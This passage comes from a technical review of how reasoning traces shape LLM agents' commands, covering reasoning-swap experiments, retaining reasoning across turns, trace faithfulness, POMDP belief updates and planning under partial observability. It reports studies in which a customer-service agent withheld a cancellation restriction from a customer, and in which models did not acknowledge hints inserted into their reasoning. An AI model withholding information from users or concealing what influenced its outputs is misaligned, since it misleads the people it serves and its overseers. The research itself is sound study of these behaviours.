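| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 44% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Reasoning, only commands kept | 1.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Reasoning, short replies kept | 2.3% | 74% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Reasoning, everything kept | 1.4% | 76% | 3.4% | 65% |

Two subtractions separate computation from notes:

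generation effect = V(no reasoning) − V(reasoning, only commands kept)

retention effect = V(reasoning, only commands kept) − V(reasoning, everything kept)

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning improved results by 20.9 percentage points, and retaining it added 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all of the benefit came from reasoning that the model wrote just before the command and that was then discarded. For Qwen3.5-9B, the effects were 10.4 and 1.4 points, with more uncertainty about their ratio. With retention, that model completed 12.7 percentage points more of its tasks, apparently because it more often locked the report before the end.

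Reasoning seems to help partly by connecting a known fact to the rule about it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files, and 106 of them involved a file that the history had last listed as locked and that hadn't flipped since. The model tried to move the file even though the prompt showed it was locked, so most of these violations didn't come from losing count of the flips. The agents without reasoning didn't fail for lack of checking either. Qwen3-8B checked files about three times per run without reasoning and about one and a half times with it.

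Generating reasoning also lowered violations in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The drop was 11.5 points for the largest model and between 15.7 and 26.4 points for the others. Larger models committed fewer violations without reasoning, so there were fewer for reasoning to prevent.

Keeping earlier reasoning mattered more in longer runs. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B sixteen turns with seven flips. The violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% when they deleted the reasoning after each turn, and 1.7% when they kept everything. The 2.8-point effect of keeping the reasoning (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1) is probably real but could be small. Keeping only the short replies didn't help.

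### Notes go out of date

Earlier reasoning also helped when the model couldn't reason afresh. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions from each model's reasoning runs and had the model choose the next command without new reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B, and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the drop came from moving fewer files. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 correct log-file moves with only its earlier reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without that earlier reasoning.

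Notes can also mislead the agent when the environment changes. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points where an earlier reply correctly described a log file as unlocked. They then had the background job announce that it had flipped the file's lock, so the file was now locked and the note was wrong. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 without them.

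They also ran the reverse case, where the flip unlocked a file, and combined the results into a score for how well the agent's moves followed the flip. A score of 1 means the agent always changed its behaviour in the right direction, and 0 means no net response. With its short replies kept, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without new reasoning and 0.33 with it. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11 without it and 0.31 with it.

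A score of 0.33 is still low. Even when it reasoned, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the file's lock status had already changed earlier in the run, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. Labelling each announcement with its position in the run cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a repeat of the test, but had no clear effect when the model did not reason.

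### Replacing the reasoning

Reasoning might help just by giving the model more tokens to compute with, whatever they contain. It might also help only by stating the current locks. Mouseli and Moayedi tested both ideas by taking 400 saved prompts per model and changing the text just before the command. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Text before the command | Violations | Attempts | Violation rate |
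| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21 | 43 | 49% |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens | 27 | 58 | 47% |
| Reasoning written for a different run | 23 | 28 | 82% |
| Correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 | 101 | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 | 52 | 6% |

The dots made no real difference, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. The table is more surprising, because it removed any need to track the flips. When asked, the model could report the locks from it perfectly, yet it often moved files that the table listed as locked. It also checked files far less and moved them far more, so it made more violations in total than with no text at all. (A gap between knowing and doing also appears in simple choice tasks.)

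Mouseli and Moayedi tested most directly whether the written reasoning influences the command, by swapping reasoning between two histories. They made pairs of prompts that differed in one word, with a log file described as locked in one version and unlocked in the other. The model reasoned about each version separately. They then gave the model one version with the reasoning it had written for the other, and had it produce only the command.

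Each pair had one version in which the file was unlocked and one in which it was locked. Using its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B did almost the same, with 41 of 104. When the reasoning stayed fixed and only the history changed, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs, so the history affected the command almost entirely through the reasoning.

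A related experiment suggests that the command follows the plan at the end of the reasoning more than the facts listed before it. Changing only the explicit statements about the lock, such as "locked" to "unlocked", altered the decision in only one pair. One edited trace contained the line "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone.

The swap result was less consistent when the lock had flipped during the run. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file with either text, so the swap changed little.

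These experiments give strong evidence that reasoning can determine a command, but in a narrow setting. Both models are small and come from one developer. The swaps test single decisions with transplanted text, and the comparison behind the generation effect doesn't hold the amount of computation fixed. The prompt always contained every observation, and Mouseli and Moayedi expect earlier reasoning to matter more when the runtime removes or summarises old observations, as it does in long runs.

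### Other tests find that keeping reasoning helps

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the MiniMax-M2 model, reports much larger gains from retention. In a post urging developers to send earlier reasoning back to the model, MiniMax (2025) gave these scores:

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
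| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The post gave no run lengths or margins of error. MiniMax's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), mentions "consistent gains" from the same kind of test but includes no figures. It describes the gains as particularly large for deep web search and software engineering, even though SWE-bench Verified, the software test, had the smallest gain in the earlier post.

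In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve maths problems with Python and also found that keeping the reasoning improved scores, in their case on all seven benchmarks. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, or about ten more correct answers in 240 attempts (30 questions, eight attempts each). The consistency across benchmarks is better evidence than any single gain.

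Retention may help more in longer runs. MiniMax argues that a model without its earlier reasoning gradually loses track of its work, and retention helped Qwen3-8B more over sixteen turns than over eight. But run length may not explain the difference from the file-lock results. The runs that He and colleagues generated for training averaged only about four turns. They don't give the length of their test runs, but if those were similar, retention helped in runs half as long as those where Mouseli and Moayedi found almost no effect.

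Training probably accounts for part of the difference. MiniMax and He and colleagues both trained their models on runs with reasoning between the commands, so deleting that reasoning at test time gives the models an unfamiliar history. Qwen3's standard prompt format, by contrast, removes earlier reasoning by default. Training can't explain all of the difference, though, because *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that the same Qwen3-8B did about 3–5% better on a test of multi-turn tool use when its reasoning stayed in the prompt.

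Deleting old reasoning can also make a model reason less. Mouseli and Moayedi saw this when they replaced the chat format with plain text. Qwen3-8B wrote almost no reasoning on 87% of turns when its history showed only commands, compared with 13% when the history included reasoning, because it copied the pattern in the history. A large "retention" effect in such a test therefore comes partly from the model writing less new reasoning. MiniMax doesn't report how much M2 reasoned in each condition.

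### What only the reasoning contains

The best explanation may be that old reasoning matters when it contains results that exist nowhere else. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger model, on 260 coding, office, security and web tasks. After each turn, they deleted about 80% of the blocks in the model's latest reasoning, choosing those whose wording was most predictable to a second model. They kept all commands and observations. The average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, so the deletions did no obvious harm.

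When an intermediate conclusion existed only in the model's reasoning, the agent later showed signs of trouble, such as working it out again or replanning, in 67.3% of cases. The rate was 36.2% when the conclusion was also in code, a file or a tool's output. This is a correlation, and harder parts of a task might both leave conclusions only in the reasoning and cause trouble. But a controlled test gave consistent results. Deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, while deleting reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code left the score unchanged.

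This explanation fits the other results fairly well. In the file-lock task, the model can recover any lock from a few lines of history, so it loses little when its notes disappear. A software repair leaves much of its progress in the files, which may be why scores on SWE-bench Verified improved so little. In a long web search, the reason for ruling out a candidate may exist only in the reasoning. Longer runs produce more such conclusions, so length would matter indirectly. None of these experiments varied run length separately from where the results were stored, so this explanation is still a guess.

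Keeping old reasoning can also worsen results. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), it lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average results on three of four conversational tasks, including the donations the model obtained in a persuasion task.

### When forced thinking lowers the score

If reasoning influences commands, it can also make them worse. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents a "think" tool, which only adds the model's private text to its history. They compared agents without the tool to agents that had to use it before every step, across five models and three kinds of task. They ran each task three times and mainly measured the chance that two separate attempts would both succeed.

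Forced thinking lowered this score in 10 of the 15 combinations. GPT-4.1 fell from 63.48% to 52.46% on retail tasks but rose from 31.33% to 40.67% on airline tasks. GPT-5 scored lower on both. These changes show that the added text affected what the agents did, but the experiment didn't test removing reasoning, because the tool adds a compulsory step to whatever reasoning a model already does.

Li, Oh and colleagues think that agents withheld useful information from users. In one task, a customer wanted to return some items and cancel a garden hose from another order. The agent without the tool explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided not to cancel. The agent with forced thinking reviewed the requests privately, then asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the restriction, and the customer confirmed.

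To test the explanation, the researchers took failed runs and added information that the agent had given the customer at the same point in a successful run. This corrected the agent's first change to an order or booking in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. Success rates barely differed, at 20.3% and 19.0%, so missing information probably explains only a minority of failures. Prompting agents to share such information worked better, raising GPT-4o's success rate with forced thinking from 52.3% to 57.6%, about the same as without the tool.

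The effect of a think step depends on the task. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a system for solving visual puzzles and found that removing a similar scratchpad lowered the success rate from 57.50% to 51.75%.

### The evidence for rationalisation

Some researchers argue that agents' reasoning is mostly a justification for choices the model would have made anyway. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested a GPT-4o-based agent on questions about general knowledge, science and maths. He had another model reverse the logic of the first reasoning step, let the agent continue from there, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the new answer with the original. He counted a violation when the answer stayed nearly the same, which happened in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for maths. Khanzadeh concludes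 that the reasoning is often "Reasoning Theater".

The method doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Write q for the question, s₁′ for the reversed step and s₂ to sₙ for the steps after it. The test measures

P(a | q, do(s₁′)) = Σ P(s₂, …, sₙ | q, s₁′) × P(a | q, s₁′, s₂, …, sₙ)

where the sum covers everything the model might write next. Suppose the altered step denies that humans cause global warming, and the model corrects this in its next sentence. The answer comes out unchanged, but the correction may be what restored it. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often did notice the contradiction and return to its original view. An unchanged answer therefore shows that one bad step didn't matter much, not that the whole text didn't. Mouseli and Moayedi's swap avoids this problem because it replaces all the reasoning and leaves the model only the command to write.

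Khanzadeh's reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The paper describes a dataset of 500 questions but an audit of 30 traces. A rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% at least 12 more, so the rates can't all come from those 30. The test also involved no tool commands or changing environment, so it was more a study of question answering than of agents.

GPT-4o's maths answers were much more sensitive to the altered step than its science answers. It can answer a familiar science question from memory but often has to work out a maths answer, and the file-lock task is closer to maths in this respect. In a board-game experiment, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) removed parts of models' reasoning, let the models continue, and concluded from the changes in their final moves that the reasoning helps cause the choice.

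Better evidence that models can decide without written reasoning comes from their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict from these activations whether a task needed a tool, without using any written reasoning. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) changed the activations. Adding a particular pattern made a model call a tool when it was prompted only to analyze, and removing the pattern suppressed calls when it was prompted to execute. These changes worked at the first token of output, before the model could have written any reasoning.

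However, deciding whether to use a tool is easier than deciding which file to move after several flips. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B was almost perfect at identifying whether a file was locked if nothing had happened to the file since the last explicit report. After an odd number of flips, the model did worse than chance because it tended to output the old value.

### Reading an agent's trace

People call reasoning "faithful" in two senses, and a trace can be faithful in one without the other. Khanzadeh asks whether the reasoning causes the answer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, ask whether the evidence available at the time supports each step. The swapped reasoning in the file-lock task was faithful only in the first sense, because it caused the command but was false given the history the model had. A correct description written after the model had settled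 on a command would be faithful only in the second.

Anyone reading a trace to explain a command should give most weight to the reasoning just before it, especially the plan at the end. A note from ten turns earlier may be out of date, and the model may not have relied on it. If the agent issued a command without reasoning, asking it afterwards what it believed is a poor substitute. Mouseli and Moayedi altered activations at different places in the prompt and found that the model's answer about a lock depended on different parts of the prompt than its command did.

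A trace can also leave out real influences. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning as though the models had written them. The hints changed the answers, but the models tended not to acknowledge this when asked. If an agent's explanation doesn't mention a motive, that is weak evidence that the motive played no part.

For an important decision, it is better to rerun the agent several times from the same history, with the relevant sentence removed or reversed, and see whether the command changes. This test requires access to the original reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep hidden. Outsiders can run it on open models such as Qwen3-8B, but only the developers can run it on the strongest closed models.

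## Acting when most of the environment is hidden

The agents in the file-lock task could always work out from their prompts whether a file was locked, but most agents have much less information. A coding agent starts without having read the code, and a web-search agent starts without a list of the pages that exist. Either agent can act on a guess about the hidden part or use a turn to find out more. Mathematicians worked out how an ideal agent would make this choice long before language models existed, and their answer is a useful standard for judging real agents.

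### The formal model

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent acting in an environment that it can see only in part. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts, which fit a coding agent as follows:

| Part | Meaning | For a coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | The states the environment could be in | Every possible combination of file contents, running programs and remote services |
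| A | The actions | Tool commands |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a turns state s into state s′ | Reading a file changes nothing; an edit changes the file |
| R(s, a) | The expected reward for action a in state s | Usually a single reward at the end of the run if the repair works |
| Ω | The observations the agent could receive | Any text that a tool can return |
| O(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o after action a leads to state s′ | A test's output depends on the code; a search tool may leave out some matches |

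"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent also needs a starting belief b₀, which gives each state a probability before the run begins. A language model gets this belief from its prompt and training. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the earlier formula for a run, the rule E that produces observations combines T and O. The POMDP separates them because a command can change the environment, reveal something about it, or both. The POMDP doesn't divide actions into those that gather information and those that make progress. For example, a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end, and a coding agent whose edit breaks a test learns something about the code.

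Xu and Fekri (2026) apply the model to language-model agents in *NeSyFS* and point out that the agent can't see the reward during a run either. In the date-parser example, the agent observed "1 passed", but the reward depended on whether the program now read the user's dates correctly, which a passing test suggests but doesn't guarantee.

Nobody can write out T and O for a real codebase, so developers don't run their agents by solving a POMDP. The POMDP framework is still useful because it shows what an agent would need to know to choose well.

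### Updating a belief

A belief b gives a probability b(s) to every state s. After action a and observation o, the agent updates it in two steps. It first predicts how the action changed the environment:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

It then corrects the prediction using the observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(x, a, o) × b̄(x)

The denominator, a sum over all states x, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The eight-file search needed only the second step, because looking for a setting doesn't move it. The file-lock task needed both steps, because a background job kept changing the locks.

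Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four squares. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. The robot starts on one of the identical squares, tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
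| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The robot has seen only ordinary squares, but it can now be fairly confident that it is at the east end. From either of the other squares, it would probably have reached the goal within two moves east. Similarly, when a coding agent searches for a function and finds no matches, how much it should conclude depends on how likely the search was to find the function if it existed.

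### Why the history is enough in principle

Someone who knows b₀, T and O can calculate the current belief from the history by applying the update once per turn. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once it is known, nothing else in the history would improve a prediction about the environment or a choice of action. An agent that reads its full history therefore has all the information an ideal agent would use.

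A language model still has to extract the belief from text. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) notes that many language-model agents handle beliefs only implicitly. The runtime stores no probabilities, and nothing checks whether the model's next command fits the evidence so far. The model also rarely has access to T and O. For example, it may lack information about how often a test fails by chance or how many matches a search tool leaves out.

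The wording and order of the history can matter too. Suppose a sensor reports "left, left, right" in one run and "right, left, left" in another. If the hidden state stays the same and the sensor's errors are independent, both sequences lead to the same belief, but a language model may respond to them differently because the texts differ. Xu and Fekri argue that long histories also contain repeated and irrelevant material that can mislead the model. Their agent instead keeps a graph of facts, such as which object is in which cabinet, and removes outdated ones.

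Exact belief updating quickly becomes impossible as the number of unknown facts grows. An environment with 20 unknown yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ possible states, just over a million, and a codebase has far more than 20. Any agent in a realistic environment has to approximate its belief, whether it stores it in text, a graph or a table of probabilities.

### The Tiger problem

The Tiger problem is a standard POMDP small enough to solve by hand. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and a treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for finding the treasure, and −100 for finding the tiger.

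If the agent opens a door without listening, its expected result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and opening the right door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens again and hears the same thing, the belief becomes

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

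and opening the right door is worth about 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = +6.7.

After the first report, the agent has a good idea where the tiger is, but it still shouldn't open a door. The penalty for opening the wrong door is ten times the reward for opening the right one, so opening a door has a positive expected value only when the agent's belief that the door is safe is above 100/110, or about 0.91. An agent that treated the most likely state as a fact would open a door after one report and lose on average.

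### When another look is worth its cost

The value of information is the expected value of the agent's best choice after it receives the information, minus that of its best choice without it. In the Tiger problem, the first report has a value of 38.5 because it raises the expected value of opening a door from −45 to −6.5. Obtaining the report reduces the agent's reward by only 1.

The second report is less straightforward. Suppose the agent has heard "left" once and has to open a door after listening one more time. The two reports agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and opening is then worth about 6.7. Otherwise they cancel out, and opening is worth −45 again. The average is

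0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 45 ≈ −6.5

which is exactly what opening now is worth. The second report has no value on these terms because it can't improve the decision. If it agrees with the first, the agent opens the same door as before, and if it disagrees, both doors are equally bad.

The second report becomes valuable when the agent can keep listening if the two reports disagree. An agent that compares only "open now" with "listen once, then open" would miss this. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore describe optimal behaviour as something like a value-of-information calculation, "only more complex".

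Suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door, and the agent listens until one side is ahead by a fixed number of reports. Its average results, without discounting, would be:

| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Average number of listens | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | +5.2 |
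| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | +4.2 |

The agent does best with a lead of three. Waiting for a lead of four makes a mistake slightly less likely, but that benefit is too small to justify the extra listening.

The same reasoning applies to a coding agent deciding whether to run another test. Before a command that it can't undo, several checks may be worthwhile even if the agent is already 97% sure. (The checks need to have independent errors, however. A search that misses a file will probably miss it again, so running the same search twice adds almost nothing.)

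### Giving the model a calculated belief

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose that a separate program update the probabilities. After each turn, their program applies the two-step formula and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities, so the model chooses its next action without seeing its earlier actions or observations. They argue that this is necessary: "No amount of reasoning over raw text recovers what Bayesian conditioning gives automatically."

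The experiment tested the idea with GPT-4o on 40 Tiger games, each of which started with one free report. One agent saw only the latest report, another kept a plain-language summary of its belief, and a third received the calculated probabilities.

| Agent | Right door | Average listens after the free report | Average discounted result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest report only | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
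| Summary in ordinary language | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Calculated belief | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | +3.1 |

The first two agents always opened a door immediately. The third usually waited for more evidence, and its 95% success rate was close to the 97% expected from an agent that waits for a lead of two.

The text-based agents' prompts gave the rewards and the latest report, but not the fact that reports were 85% accurate. Without that number, the agents couldn't calculate that opening was worth −6.5. The third agent didn't need it, because the separate program had already used it to produce the probabilities. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of calculating the belief with the effect of knowing how reliable the sensor is, so it doesn't rule out reasoning in text as a replacement for Bayesian updating.

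Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned to test chain-of-thought and ReAct agents but didn't have the budget. They criticise the method of having an agent read a growing history of its reports, but no agent in their experiment used it.

The gain is also uncertain. In a second set of games, the calculated-belief agent opened the right door in 21 of 25, and a version that skipped the prediction step did so in 23 of 25. The two versions are effectively the same agent here, because the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens and there is no change to predict. That agent's success rates were therefore 84%, 92% and 95%, and the lowest is hardly better than the text-based agents' 80%.

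In a larger test, the agents tried to break into six simulated computers, each either vulnerable or secure. Scans gave imperfect evidence of which were vulnerable. The agent with the written summary had the best average result, at 7.9, compared with −2.8 for the calculated belief and −5.4 for the latest report alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this doesn't show that the summary was better. The Bayesian update behind the calculated belief used a model of the environment that treated attacks as uninformative, so a failed attack didn't lower the estimated probability that the computer was vulnerable.

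Chattopadhayay and Halder do prove that an agent that sees only the correct belief will have the same action probabilities after any two histories that lead to that belief. An agent that reads text has no such guarantee. This doesn't mean that it can't do the calculation, though. In the Tiger problem, it only has to count the reports. If one side is ahead by d reports, the probability that the tiger is there is

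1 / (1 + (0.15/0.85)ᵈ)

A model could work this out in its reasoning, and an agent with Python could run the full two-step update whenever it knows T and O. But a correct belief does not ensure a good choice. In the file-lock task, a correct table of every lock helped Qwen3-8B less than its own reasoning did.

### Correct diagnosis, expensive decisions

A bad result can come from a wrong belief or from a bad decision based on a correct one. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tried to separate the two. Their agents spent 26 weeks ordering stock for a simulated electronics importer. The simulation hid six things from them: the condition of a supplier, the port, the canal route, the freight market, product quality and customer demand.

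Each week, the agent saw noisy signs of these conditions, such as the number of days ships waited for a berth. It then placed an order and had to write down its reasons. Sea freight started at $4 per unit and usually took three weeks, air freight cost $15 and took one, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20. An agent that noticed a problem early could therefore often avoid a much larger cost.

The agent's orders affected costs but never the hidden conditions, so Deb and Krishnan could replay exactly the same 26 weeks with other decision-makers. They used two programs for comparison. One ignored all the warning signs and ordered enough each week to bring stock back to a fixed level. The other received the same observations as the language model, updated an exact belief about each hidden condition, simulated about 200 possible futures and took the cheapest action from a short list. They then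 gave each agent a skill score:

skill = (cost of fixed rule − cost of agent) / (cost of fixed rule − cost of Bayesian program)

An agent scores 0 if its cost matches the fixed rule's and 1 if it matches the Bayesian program's. In one scenario, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the fixed rule, Claude saved $562 and the Bayesian program saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

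Each model ran 50 scenarios. To measure what the models had noticed, a smaller model read their written reasons and recorded which conditions they described as a current problem.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the fixed rule | Diagnosed weeks with a shortage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
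| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

All four models named most problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. On average, Grok and DeepSeek would have done better to ignore the warning signs and follow the fixed rule.

In one scenario, Claude recognised that the port was congested and stopped ordering by sea. By week 22 it had no stock, but it still ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck in the congestion it had identified. Each of its four weeks without stock cost between $660 and $823. The Bayesian program kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the port cleared.

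DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered another 80 units by sea, although 117 were already in transit and customers bought only about 20 per week. It still had to pay for all this after the canal reopened, and it scored −1.45.

The shortage column is a poor measure of whether a model failed to act. For every model, shortages were more common in weeks when it correctly named a problem than in weeks with a problem it didn't name correctly. The worst weeks are easier to notice and also more likely to bring shortages. Some shortages also resulted from orders placed weeks earlier.

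Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' failures come mainly from their decisions, not from their beliefs. This is plausible, but whether a model names a problem is a weak test of what it believes. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that named every condition every week would have a perfect detection rate. The Bayesian program also knew the true probabilities, such as the 85% chance that port congestion would last another week, while the language models had only a description in words. Claude's decision to wait depended on how long the congestion would last, so it may have come partly from a bad estimate of that time.

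The differences between the language models are harder to explain this way, because all four received the same description. GPT-5.4 and Grok named almost the same share of problems, but GPT-5.4 handled them far more cheaply. Each model ran each scenario only once, so scores for single scenarios are less reliable than the averages.

### Planning on assumptions

An agent can save turns by assuming facts it hasn't checked. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares step-by-step agents, which rely only on facts they know or have observed, with agents that guess the missing facts, plan all the way to the goal, and replan when a move fails.

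In the main test, the agent had to fetch a coin in a nine-room building. It knew which room contained the coin but not how the rooms were connected. Some of the agents that planned ahead also received ten statistics, for example that room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of the layouts. Averaged over three models and 100 layouts, the results for agents that wrote their own moves were:

| Agent | Success | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
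| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Planning ahead, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Planning ahead, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

All the agents almost always found the coin. With the statistics, agents that planned ahead made about 40% fewer model calls than those that went step by step, but they made many more failed moves. Without the statistics, planning ahead saved few calls, and moves failed even more often.

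The better approach depends on how much harm a failed move does. With the statistics, planning ahead saved about 1.8 model calls per task and caused about 1.5 extra failures, so it was worthwhile if a failure was less harmful than about 1.2 extra calls. Without the statistics, that threshold fell to about 0.2 calls. Planning ahead therefore makes sense when the agent has good information to guess from and can undo its mistakes, such as a wrong click. Huang and colleagues recommend the step-by-step approach when mistakes are expensive or irreversible, as in automated laboratory work.

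Some agents planned ahead at first and switched to going step by step after several failures, which also worked fairly well. With the statistics, these agents averaged 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls.

The results were similar in a household task where agents could rely on common sense about where people keep things. When DeepSeek-Flash planned ahead, its calls per task fell from 5.7 to 3.8, but its failed attempts rose from 1.3 to 2.8.

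The comparison leaves out an agent that uses the statistics to decide which room to check first, without planning a whole route around them. An ideal POMDP agent would use the statistics this way, and this approach might avoid many of the failures while still saving calls. Huang and colleagues did not give the step-by-step agents the statistics because they count any use of unobserved information as a form of commitment.

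Huang and colleagues also report that models treated the statistics "nearly as facts". Their evidence comes from another version of the test, in which the model wrote a formal description of the building and a conventional planning program found the route. The models often wrote the likelier connections into their descriptions as though they were certain. But they had little choice, because the format cannot express an 86% probability. Even an ideal agent might include a connection with that probability if it had to commit to one map.

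Gemini-3-Flash provides better evidence. With the statistics, it made 0.79 failed moves per task that contradicted known connections, up from 0.47 without them. In some cases, it had found that a likely connection didn't exist, then put it back on the map. A Bayesian agent wouldn't do this, because a direct observation settles the question whatever the starting probability was. The statistics were accurate because the researchers had calculated them from the same 100 layouts. It is therefore unclear how much harm misleading statistics would do.

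### Navigating a map without tools

Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested how well models explore when a separate program records what they have seen. The model moved through a grid of 19 by 21 squares and saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. The program added each view to a map and showed the model its current and previous versions. The model then chose up, down, left or right. It couldn't use tools or write code, so these results don't apply directly to agents that could give the map to a route-finding program.

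Nine models tried three maps, with up to 400 moves per attempt. GPT-5 reached the goal every time. Without worked examples in its prompt, it averaged 26, 48 and 32 moves on the three maps, where the shortest routes took 26, 25 and 24. Some of the extra moves were probably unavoidable, because GPT-5 couldn't see the whole map. Sandfuchs and colleagues didn't test a conventional exploration program, which would have shown how many were unavoidable.

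Most of the other models did much worse. On the second map, only GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B ever reached the goal without worked examples. When the task was to reveal as much of the hardest map as possible, Llama-3.3-70B uncovered 16% of it, compared with 36% for random moves. Many models tended to move up or right and got stuck in loops, often in corners, sometimes for more than 100 moves. These are older models, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's best agents.

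The loops show a limit of the advice to show a model only its belief. In this grid, the walls never move and the agent always knows its position, so the current map contains everything an ideal agent would need from the history to choose its next move. But when a weaker model circles without revealing new squares, it returns to almost the same prompt and is likely to make the same choice again. A record of its moves could show that it is stuck. Sandfuchs and colleagues kept the history short because they found that longer histories also caused confusion and looping, though they give no figures for this.

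## How exploration is organised over hundreds of steps

A conventional search program wouldn't have circled as the weaker models did in the grid, because it keeps a queue of places still to try. It also has a rule for discarding options and a stack of earlier positions to return to. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes one that explores the possible paths through a piece of software. A language model marks suspicious places in the code, but the program chooses every path by fixed rules. It first extends paths close to the marked places, then paths that leave an unmarked loop, then paths that have gone deeper. If it executes 35 million instructions without reaching new code, it picks a path at random.

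An agent that chooses all its own commands has to do the same jobs through the text it writes:

| Job | Search program | Agent |
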